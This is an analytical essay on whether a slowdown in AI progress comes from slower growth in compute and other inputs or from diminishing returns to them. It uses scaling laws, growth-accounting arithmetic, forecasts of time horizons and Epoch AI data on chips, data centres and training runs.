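# Separating a slowdown in AI inputs from diminishing returns to those inputs

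## Two reasons AI progress can slow

AI developers make models more capable mostly by adding inputs: computing power ("compute"), data, money and research effort. Progress can therefore slow because developers add inputs more slowly, or because each addition improves capability less than it used to. Outsiders often can't tell these two apart, because they can try the finished model but rarely see what went into it.

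Suppose a company releases three models in a row, and the third improves on the second by much less than the second improved on the first. If the third took 100 times as much compute to train as the second, adding compute is probably yielding less than it did. If it took 3 times as much, a small improvement is about what one should expect. Outsiders often do not know how much compute was used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has had to estimate the compute behind some models from their benchmark scores, because the developers disclosed too little. Such estimates do not help here, because they assume the relation between compute and performance that is in doubt.

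Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) gives the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 as 4e21 arithmetic operations (a 4 followed by 21 zeros), GPT-3 as 3e23 and GPT-4 as 2e25. Each model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and people came to expect improvements as large as those that followed. In November 2024, when the press reported that the next models were disappointing their makers, the writer Gwern responded in a reader comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. Gwern pointed out that the rumours left out how much larger the new training runs were, and that nobody should be surprised by subtle gains after only a tenfold increase.

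### The terms

Researchers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. A model's training compute is the total FLOP of its final training run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a standard laptop would need 30 million years to complete a run of 1e27 FLOP. At that rate, GPT-4's training run would take a laptop about 600,000 years.

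R&D compute includes the final training run, every experiment, and every run that never became a product. The final run is the smaller part, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. Final-run compute and total R&D compute can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while its spending on R&D compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

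Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then makes the model better at particular tasks and at reasoning, often through reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same prediction error after pre-training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

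Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses when it answers. A reasoning model that writes pages of working before it solves a mathematics problem uses far more than a model that replies at once.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's prediction error, or loss, from its size, data and compute. For compute alone the simplest version is

L = k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. OpenAI's original paper on the subject, from 2020, put α at about 0.05. Ord works out what so small a number means: to halve the loss, a developer must double the compute twenty times over, which is a factor of about a million. Put the other way, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. A lower loss is also not the same thing as a more useful product. Interconnects' *Scaling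 realities* made this point during the 2024 dispute: scaling can go on working in the technical sense while the average user notices less and less improvement.

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, probably with a smaller training run. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. In Ord's example, training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than the growth in training compute, and Bengio and colleagues put it at a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

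### Three statements that sound alike

People who speak of "diminishing returns" in AI may mean any of three things, and only two of them describe a slowdown.

The weakest is that equal gains need multiplied inputs. This follows from any power law like the one above, and it held throughout the years of fastest progress. A developer who multiplies compute by the same factor every year gets the same percentage reduction in loss every year, while costs rise rapidly. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". Gwern's comment makes the same point to economists: AI researchers had measured the diminishing returns from the start and used the curves to plan their models. If the next step in 2024 or 2026 costs ten times as much as the last, that is what the scaling law predicts, and it does not show whether progress is slowing.

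The claim that returns have fallen is stronger, because it means that the gain from each tenfold increase in compute has itself dropped. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* reserves the term for results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. Testing the claim therefore requires both the size of the gain and the size of the increase in compute. With the 2020 exponent, a 70-fold increase, like those between the early GPT models, lowers the loss by 19%. If the next model lowers it by only 5%, that figure alone doesn't show that returns have fallen, because the same law predicts 5% for a 3-fold increase. After a 100-fold increase, for which the law predicts 21%, a result of 5% would be a serious shortfall.

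Returns can also appear to fall because of how progress is measured. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would apparently reach about 80%, and a trillion-dollar one only 90%. Because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, the gains would have to shrink near the top even if the loss kept falling at the expected rate.

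In an input slowdown, developers multiply their inputs by a smaller factor each year than before. In September 2025 Epoch AI observed that most of the best models of the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models had been growing 5 times a year, which compounds to about 56 times over the same period. Some developers did train much larger models, but these did not clearly outperform the leaders. Anyone who assumed that the best models were also the biggest would have overestimated the inputs by more than a factor of ten, and so underestimated the returns.

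One input can slow while another keeps its pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power added by each quarter's chip sales grew about 6 times in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It still puts the growth of frontier training compute since 2020 at 5 times a year. A developer can expand its training compute faster than its chip supply for a while by giving a larger share of its chips to training. Progress also does not have to slow when one input does. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains for GPT-5 over GPT-4, as it had for GPT-4 over GPT-3, despite GPT-5's modest training run.

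The question was still open in November 2026. On November 10, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relayed that study's conclusion that scaling is hitting limits. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of pre-training loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took it as the first real confirmation from a closed laboratory that pre-training had not stalled. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That is strong evidence against a plateau in pre-training at OpenAI. But their graph plots loss against release date, so it doesn't show whether the faster decline came from much larger runs, better methods, or both. Explaining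 an acceleration requires separating these causes, just as explaining a slowdown does.

### What the diagnosis does to a forecast

Suppose a developer's training compute has been growing 5 times a year. If that growth drops to about 2.2 times, the developer completes half as many tenfold increases in compute each year, so the yearly capability gain halves. The yearly gain also halves if compute keeps growing 5 times a year but each tenfold increase improves capability half as much. The two cases look identical on a graph of capability over time, but they differ in what happens when more chips become available. If compute growth had slowed, the developer can return to the old pace by restoring the old growth rate, and may even catch up in a jump. If returns had diminished, keeping the old pace would require growing compute 25 times a year, which nobody has the money or the chips to do for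 long.

An input slowdown caused by a hardware shortage therefore has a roughly predictable end. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. Transformer's account of 2025 describes a pause of this kind. OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them for months, while customers and experiments needed the same machines. The constraint was already loosening by December. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could do that many each month, and expected another site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

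Input slowdowns can be long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying its result, as companies move from renting chips to building data centres and finally to building chip factories. If the trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but on this estimate it would arrive around 2035. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding cannot sustain the pace, and repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050. Ord (2026), in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, adds the general point that inputs cannot grow exponentially forever.

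In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a given success rate. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of R and D compute, so halving one halves the other. Under OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Models that complete one-month tasks at a 50% success rate then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate the delay is seven years. The dates without a slowdown extend the trend from 2019 to 2025, so the length of the delay is more informative than the years themselves. The calculation also assumes constant returns to compute. They checked this assumption on two families of models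 and found it roughly right, with some levelling off among the largest. If returns fell as well, the delays would be longer.

Diminishing returns can't be forecast from a construction schedule. They last until someone changes the method, and nobody can say in advance when that will happen or how much it will help. Bengio and colleagues compare one of their slower scenarios for 2030 to the history of antibiotics, where discoveries came quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then slowed as researchers exhausted what the existing methods could find. In AI, a new method recently had the opposite effect. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that kind of training. A forecaster who had extended the earlier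 trend would have badly underestimated progress, and could not have foreseen the change by counting chips or data centres.

### When one cause produces the other

Low returns can cause a slowdown in inputs, because developers and investors decide how much to spend partly by what the last round of spending achieved. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step, since a failed thousandfold bet would be ruinous. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply cut investment if revenue disappoints, which would substantially slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. An analyst who saw only the smaller training runs would then report an input slowdown and miss that low returns had caused it.

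A smaller training run can also mean that the developer found a better way to improve its model. In Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, new post-training techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance, and OpenAI, under pressure from competitors and short of time, focused on post-training. Each tenfold increase in pre-training compute may still have improved performance as much as before, but post-training offered larger gains for the same resources.

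Slower growth in inputs can also reduce the returns to them. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. When compute grows more slowly, methods also improve more slowly, usually after a delay. An observer who tracks only final training runs would see smaller gains from each new run and might blame the scaling law, even though the cause was that the developer had fewer chips for experiments.

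## The arithmetic of splitting a slowdown into its parts

One multiplication is enough to divide a slowdown between inputs and returns, provided someone has measured both. Choose an index of capability and let g be the number of points it gains in a year. Let e be the yearly growth of effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten), and let r be the return, meaning the points gained for each OOM. Then

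g = r × e

The formula is true by definition, since r is g divided by e. It is useful because r and e have different causes, and because anyone who knows two of the three numbers can calculate the third.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and factors that multiply become sums when one counts them in OOM, so

e = c + a

where c is the yearly growth of training compute and a is yearly algorithmic progress. Epoch AI puts c at 0.7, which is the fivefold yearly growth in OOM. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a is about 0.5, and e is about 1.2. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative total of 1 OOM a year.

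Growth in training compute can be split further into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 OOM) and that chips' performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year (0.17 OOM). Together these make 0.71 OOM a year, close to the measured growth in training compute. A developer whose budget stopped growing would therefore still gain about 0.17 OOM a year from better chips. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) derives a similar split for a model's loss, in which the scaling law's exponent determines how much compute an improvement takes and the rate of efficiency gains determines how soon that compute becomes available.

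Adding c and a assumes that a threefold improvement in algorithms is worth the same as tripling compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that this holds only if new algorithms help small and large models equally, and there is evidence that they help large models more. The sum is still a reasonable starting point.

### Splitting a change

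Now suppose that capability growth falls from one period to the next, and that both r and e have changed. Write Δ for a change, r̄ for the average of the old and new returns, and ē for the average of the old and new input growth. Then

Δg = (r̄ × Δe) + (ē × Δr)

The r̄ × Δe term is the part due to inputs, and the ē × Δr term is the part due to returns. Multiplying them out shows that they add up exactly to the change in g.

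Take an invented index that gains 12 points per OOM. Effective compute grows 1.2 OOM a year, so the index rises 14.4 points a year. Then its growth halves to 7.2 points. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Input growth (OOM a year) | Return (points per OOM) | Index growth (points a year) | Loss due to inputs | Loss due to returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1.2 | 12 | 14.4 | | |
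| Inputs only | 0.6 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Returns only | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

In the mixed case, the drop of 0.4 in input growth, multiplied by the average return of 10.5, accounts for 4.2 points of the slowdown. The drop of 3 in the return, multiplied by the average input growth of 1.0, accounts for the other 3.0 points.

The averages matter because the two changes interact. If we value the drop in inputs at the old return, it accounts for 4.8 points of the slowdown, and the drop in returns on the smaller inputs accounts for the other 2.4. If we start with the drop in returns, each accounts for 3.6. The share due to inputs is therefore two-thirds or one-half, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. The midpoint formula averages the two orders. This is a convention, and when both changes are large, a careful analyst would also report the range.

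Without a figure for compute, nobody can tell the three explanations apart. Every pair of numbers whose product is 7.2 fits the index equally well. More benchmark results wouldn't help, because they would only measure the product more precisely.

A figure for compute may not be enough either, because the present uncertainty about algorithmic progress is wide enough to reverse the diagnosis. Suppose the developer discloses that its training compute used to grow by 0.7 OOM a year and now grows by only 0.3, or about a doubling each year. To find e, an outsider must still add algorithmic progress, which Bengio and colleagues put at a factor of 2 to 6 a year, or 0.3 to 0.8 OOM. If algorithmic progress is now at the bottom of that range, e is 0.6, the return is still 12 points per OOM, and the slowdown is entirely due to inputs. If it is at the top, e is almost 1.1, the return has fallen to about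 6.7, and diminishing returns account for about 6 of the 7.2 lost points.

The measured figures don't yet agree. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points per OOM. At 1.2 OOM a year, the index should gain 18 points a year, but it has gained only 14 a year, even since reasoning models appeared. One likely reason for the gap is that the estimate compares models from different years. Later models had both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope probably includes some of the gains from algorithms. Adding algorithmic progress to the inputs then counts those gains twice.

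### Growth accounting

Economists have split growth into parts this way since Robert Solow published *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* in 1957. Solow took the growth in American output per hour worked from 1909 to 1949, subtracted what additional capital could explain, and attributed the rest to technical change. Output per hour had roughly doubled, and capital explained only about an eighth of the increase. Economists call the other seven-eighths the Solow residual. It includes the effects of inventions, but also of better-educated workers, errors in the data and anything else Solow had not measured as an input.

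Algorithmic progress in AI is usually a residual too. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers seldom observe it directly, so they take the growth in capability that training compute doesn't explain and attribute it to algorithms. To do this they must assume a return, and a wrong assumption can hide a fall in returns. In the mixed case above, suppose training compute grows 0.3 OOM a year and algorithms still contribute 0.5. An analyst who assumes that the return is still 12 divides the annual gain of 7.2 points by 12, gets input growth of 0.6, and subtracts compute's 0.3 to conclude that algorithms now contribute only 0.3. The analyst then attributes the whole slowdown to inputs, although falling returns caused 3.0 of the 7.2 lost points.

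Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, applied this kind of accounting to work done with AI. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%, and Merali attributed 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to algorithms. These figures are roughly consistent with each other. A tenfold increase in compute went with a 6.3% cut in task time, so compute growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year would bring a cut of about 4.4%, a little over half of the total. But Merali used a model's release date as a proxy for its algorithms, so the 44% includes all improvement over time that didn't come from compute.

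Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb extended the approach to research itself in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split growth into research effort multiplied by research productivity, which has the same form as e and r. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year. Over the same period the research effort behind each doubling grew more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7% a year. Chip density kept growing at the same rate because the industry added researchers as fast as their productivity fell, so steady progress doesn't show that returns are steady.

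Cunningham and colleagues make a similar calculation for AI. They measure research effort by combining the growth of staff and of experimental compute, each weighted by its share of spending, and provisionally assume that effort about triples every year. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. If both figures are right, research effort triples each year while the growth rate of efficiency stays the same, so research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls by two-thirds a year, far faster than in chips. Both figures are rough. The estimate for algorithms dates from 2024, and the laboratories publish almost nothing about how much inference compute they use for research.

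### When algorithms depend on compute

The invented example treated compute and algorithms as separate inputs, but researchers need compute to develop algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues included this dependence in their model of the time horizon, which uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

The model has four quantities. Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply training compute. Effective compute is A × C, and the time horizon depends on nothing else:

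Y = F(A × C)

If F is a power law, every OOM of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. With γ for the exponent of that power law, and g for the growth rate of each quantity, the equation becomes

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

This is the basic identity again, with γ as the return.

The next equation describes how researchers find ideas. It comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

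dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the improvement in algorithms per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments speed up research. The exponent β sets how much harder it becomes to improve algorithms by a further 1% as they get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g_A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If algorithms improve slowly, the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom and g_A rises. If they improve quickly, the bottom grows faster and g_A falls. The growth rate settles where the two balance, which is where λ × g_E equals β × g_A. Therefore

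g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would still find improvements, but at a declining rate.

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, g_R, and

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

Time horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant too. The coefficient on g_R is therefore constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

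Much of the effect of R&D compute on the time horizon comes through better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 from models of different sizes trained by the same method, and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, the time horizon becomes a little under 3 times longer if training compute grows tenfold and algorithms stay the same. If R&D compute grows tenfold, it becomes nearly 8 times longer once algorithms have caught up.

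The delay before algorithms catch up can make returns seem to fall. In this example, the invented index's return stays at 12 points per OOM. Training compute has been growing by 0.7 OOM a year, and algorithms have added another 0.5 OOM a year. A chip shortage then halves the growth of all compute.

At first, researchers are still finishing and releasing ideas from earlier experiments, so algorithms still add 0.5 OOM. Effective compute grows by 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 OOM, and the index gains 10.2 points. Later, algorithmic progress halves as well. Effective compute then grows by 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 OOM, and the index gains 7.2 points. The return is 12 points per OOM in both periods. But an analyst who knows the compute figures and assumes that algorithms still add 0.5 OOM would divide 7.2 by 0.85, get about 8.5 points per OOM, and wrongly conclude that returns had fallen by nearly a third.

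An analyst who ignores algorithms and divides the index's gains by growth in training compute alone would wrongly conclude that returns rose and then fell. The index gained about 21 points per order of magnitude of training compute before the shortage, 29 in the first phase of the slowdown, and 21 again later.

In their model, Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the adjustment at a matter of months while compute grows fast, and slightly longer in a slowdown. Their equations leave out the time developers need to train and release an AI model, and that time lengthens the delay. A false fall in returns might therefore appear a model generation or more after compute growth drops.

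Algorithmic progress may also depend more directly on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that just two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more compute in larger runs. If models stopped growing, part of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too, even if researchers had as many ideas as before.

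### The forecast, and whether AI can replace compute

To forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues multiply expected compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. They reconstructed OpenAI's past R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, which involved some guesswork about chips and prices. For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, then held growth at the rate projected for 2029–2030. For one-month tasks, this gives the delays stated earlier of four years at a 50% success rate and seven years at 80%.

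The delay is longer at 80% reliability than at 50% because models reach any given task length at 50% first, so fewer doublings remain at that level when compute growth slows in about 2028. If the doubling time of the time horizon lengthens from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away slips by 14 months, and one ten doublings away slips by almost six years. When Whitfill and colleagues also let γ decline as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability increases from two years to seven.

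The forecast assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The more serious objection is that AI systems may supply much more labour than hiring could.

There is now some evidence for this from inside a laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) adds that the growth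 of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up. If compute were the only limit on research, the pace of progress should not have doubled.

But the evidence has gaps. Davidson notes that hiring or experimental compute might have sped up even though training compute did not, which matters because experimental compute drives algorithmic progress in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Davidson concludes that the result counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, but leaves open a milder one in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

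AI labour also depends on compute, because part of models' capability comes from larger training runs and they need chips to run on. More capable models do more research, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by 15% for progress to accelerate with no growth in compute or staff. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, which they think is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity.

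As long as the feedback stays below that threshold and its strength is constant, their equations still imply that slower growth in compute and staff eventually slows algorithmic progress in proportion. In that case, AI labour amplifies the effect of compute without replacing it. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues would fail if the feedback kept strengthening, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it has been strengthening.

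Time horizons have grown much faster than the forecast assumed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, whereas the forecast extrapolated a doubling every 7 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A working month is about 167 hours, less than three doublings away, so at this pace models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in the second half of 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute begins after that, so it could not delay this milestone, but it could still delay when models reach longer time horizons or higher success rates.

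The new trend contradicts the forecast's dates more clearly than its central claim, because the compute slowdown hasn't happened yet. But it does cast doubt on the assumption that time horizons can grow only in fixed proportion to R&D compute. Under that assumption, doubling the growth rate of time horizons requires doubling the growth rate of compute. From 2018 to 2025 OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so its R&D compute would now have to grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's public figures for the industry are much lower, with training compute growing fivefold a year and the computing power of newly sold chips growing 2.5-fold. Better algorithms, AI labour or a higher return must therefore explain at least part of the acceleration.

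An explanation based on inputs is also possible. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted the tenfold pace early in 2026 and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. An input that starts as a small part of the budget can grow much faster than the budget, but only until it becomes a large part. By November 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's trend.

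Errors in the measured horizons are unlikely to change this comparison much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. One type of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3, though that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time as well.

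### How the choice of measure changes the return

The return is a number of points per OOM, so it depends on the scale that defines a point. Suppose every OOM of effective compute triples the time horizon, from 1 hour to 3, then 9, then 27. Measured in hours, the successive gains are 2, 6 and 18, and returns seem to rise steeply. Measured in doublings, each gain is about 1.6 and returns are constant. Whitfill and colleagues use the logarithm of the time horizon, so when they find constant returns, they mean that each OOM multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

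Even equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared this with the time it takes a human. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer's models improved by the same amount with every tenfold increase in inputs, their time horizon would grow quickly through this range and then slow down, and an analyst could mistake the slowdown for diminishing returns.

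METR's published trend seems to have avoided most of this distortion, partly by luck. Its standard method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their scores almost matched METR's horizons. The published figures may therefore measure ability better than they measure time horizon in the strict sense. This agreement may not last, because there's no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks beyond about 30 hours. If it rose faster or slower among those tasks, the measured return would change even if the real return stayed the same.

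The ECI avoids the conversion into human time, but its points don't correspond to any quantity outside the index. They come from a formula that assumes a particular relationship between ability and score on every benchmark. A different formula could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, which would again change the estimated return.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the scale. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of capability, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because software can easily check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models had no access to external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The identity then gives a higher return on some tasks and an unchanged return on others, for the same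 developers and the same growth in compute. An index that combines many benchmarks averages these returns, so its overall return depends partly on which benchmarks it includes.

Merali measured three different returns from the same models. When the models worked alone, the quality of their output rose steadily with training compute. When professionals used them, the work went faster with each tenfold increase in compute, but its quality did not improve across model generations. Merali suggests that people stopped once the work was good enough. A company that judged AI by the quality of its consultants' finished reports would have measured a return of about zero, even though the models were improving.

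## Measuring spending and training compute

To calculate a return on compute, an analyst needs to know how much compute went into a model, but companies publish much more about their spending. Investors supply money, companies use it to buy chips and build data centres to hold them, and a developer assigns some of the chips to a training run. Each step takes time and grows at its own rate, so growth in spending is a poor guide to growth in training compute.

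### From money to a training run

Epoch AI tracks almost every step. The growth rates in this table are its estimates, published between May and November 2026.

| Step | Measure | Growth a year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | About 1.7 times | About half a year to obtain tens of thousands of chips |
| Chips bought | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times (about 6 times in 2023) | Three to six months before new chips are working |
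| Data centre built | Computing power of the largest single site | About 3.3 times | About two years from first construction to one gigawatt |
| Chips available to a developer | OpenAI's total computing power | About 4 times in both 2024 and 2025 | – |
| Training run | FLOP in the largest language-model runs | 5 times, on average since 2020 | About 100 days, sometimes much longer |

The spending in the first row covers more than chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, but part of that pays for maintaining existing systems, and part pays for leases and power contracts that will provide compute only later.

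Growth gets faster at almost every step, from 1.7 times a year for spending to 5 times for the largest runs. Better chips explain the first increase, since performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5. But 1.49 is an average, and the rate has varied. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the earlier period, a company had to spend almost twice as much to get twice the compute.

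The leading developers' compute has grown faster than chip sales because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, when it still used only 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation. Developers can't outgrow the world's total indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years.

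Longer training runs also add a little to the growth in compute. According to Epoch AI, training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that started later, with better chips and algorithms, would do better. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

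Once developers can neither take a larger share of the world's chips nor train for longer, their training compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. If that supply grew 2.5-fold a year, training compute would grow by 0.4 OOM a year instead of 0.7. This large input slowdown could happen even if investors kept raising their spending at the same rate.

Growth in chip supply may already be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new chip capacity has declined since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

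### Delays

Chip sales overstate the compute in use. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were in operation if chips take one quarter to start working, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

Data centres typically take two years to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years, which includes projections for sites that were still unfinished. To date construction, Epoch AI looks for cleared land in satellite images and checks local permits. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI assumes it needs another 150 days before it can operate, or longer if no cooling or power equipment is visible by then.

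Some of these delays overlap, because companies order chips while the building goes up. But construction, training and the few months before release still add up to about two and a half years. A developer that started building a gigawatt site at the beginning of 2024 would have released the first model to use all of it in the second half of 2026, although parts of the site would have been useful earlier.

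An analyst who compares this year's models with this year's spending overstates the input if last year's budget paid for the training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of compute spending at 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times a year for Anthropic. At those rates, using the budget from one year too late makes the input look three or four times larger than it was, and the return on it correspondingly worse.

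### How spending can rise while the largest run stands still

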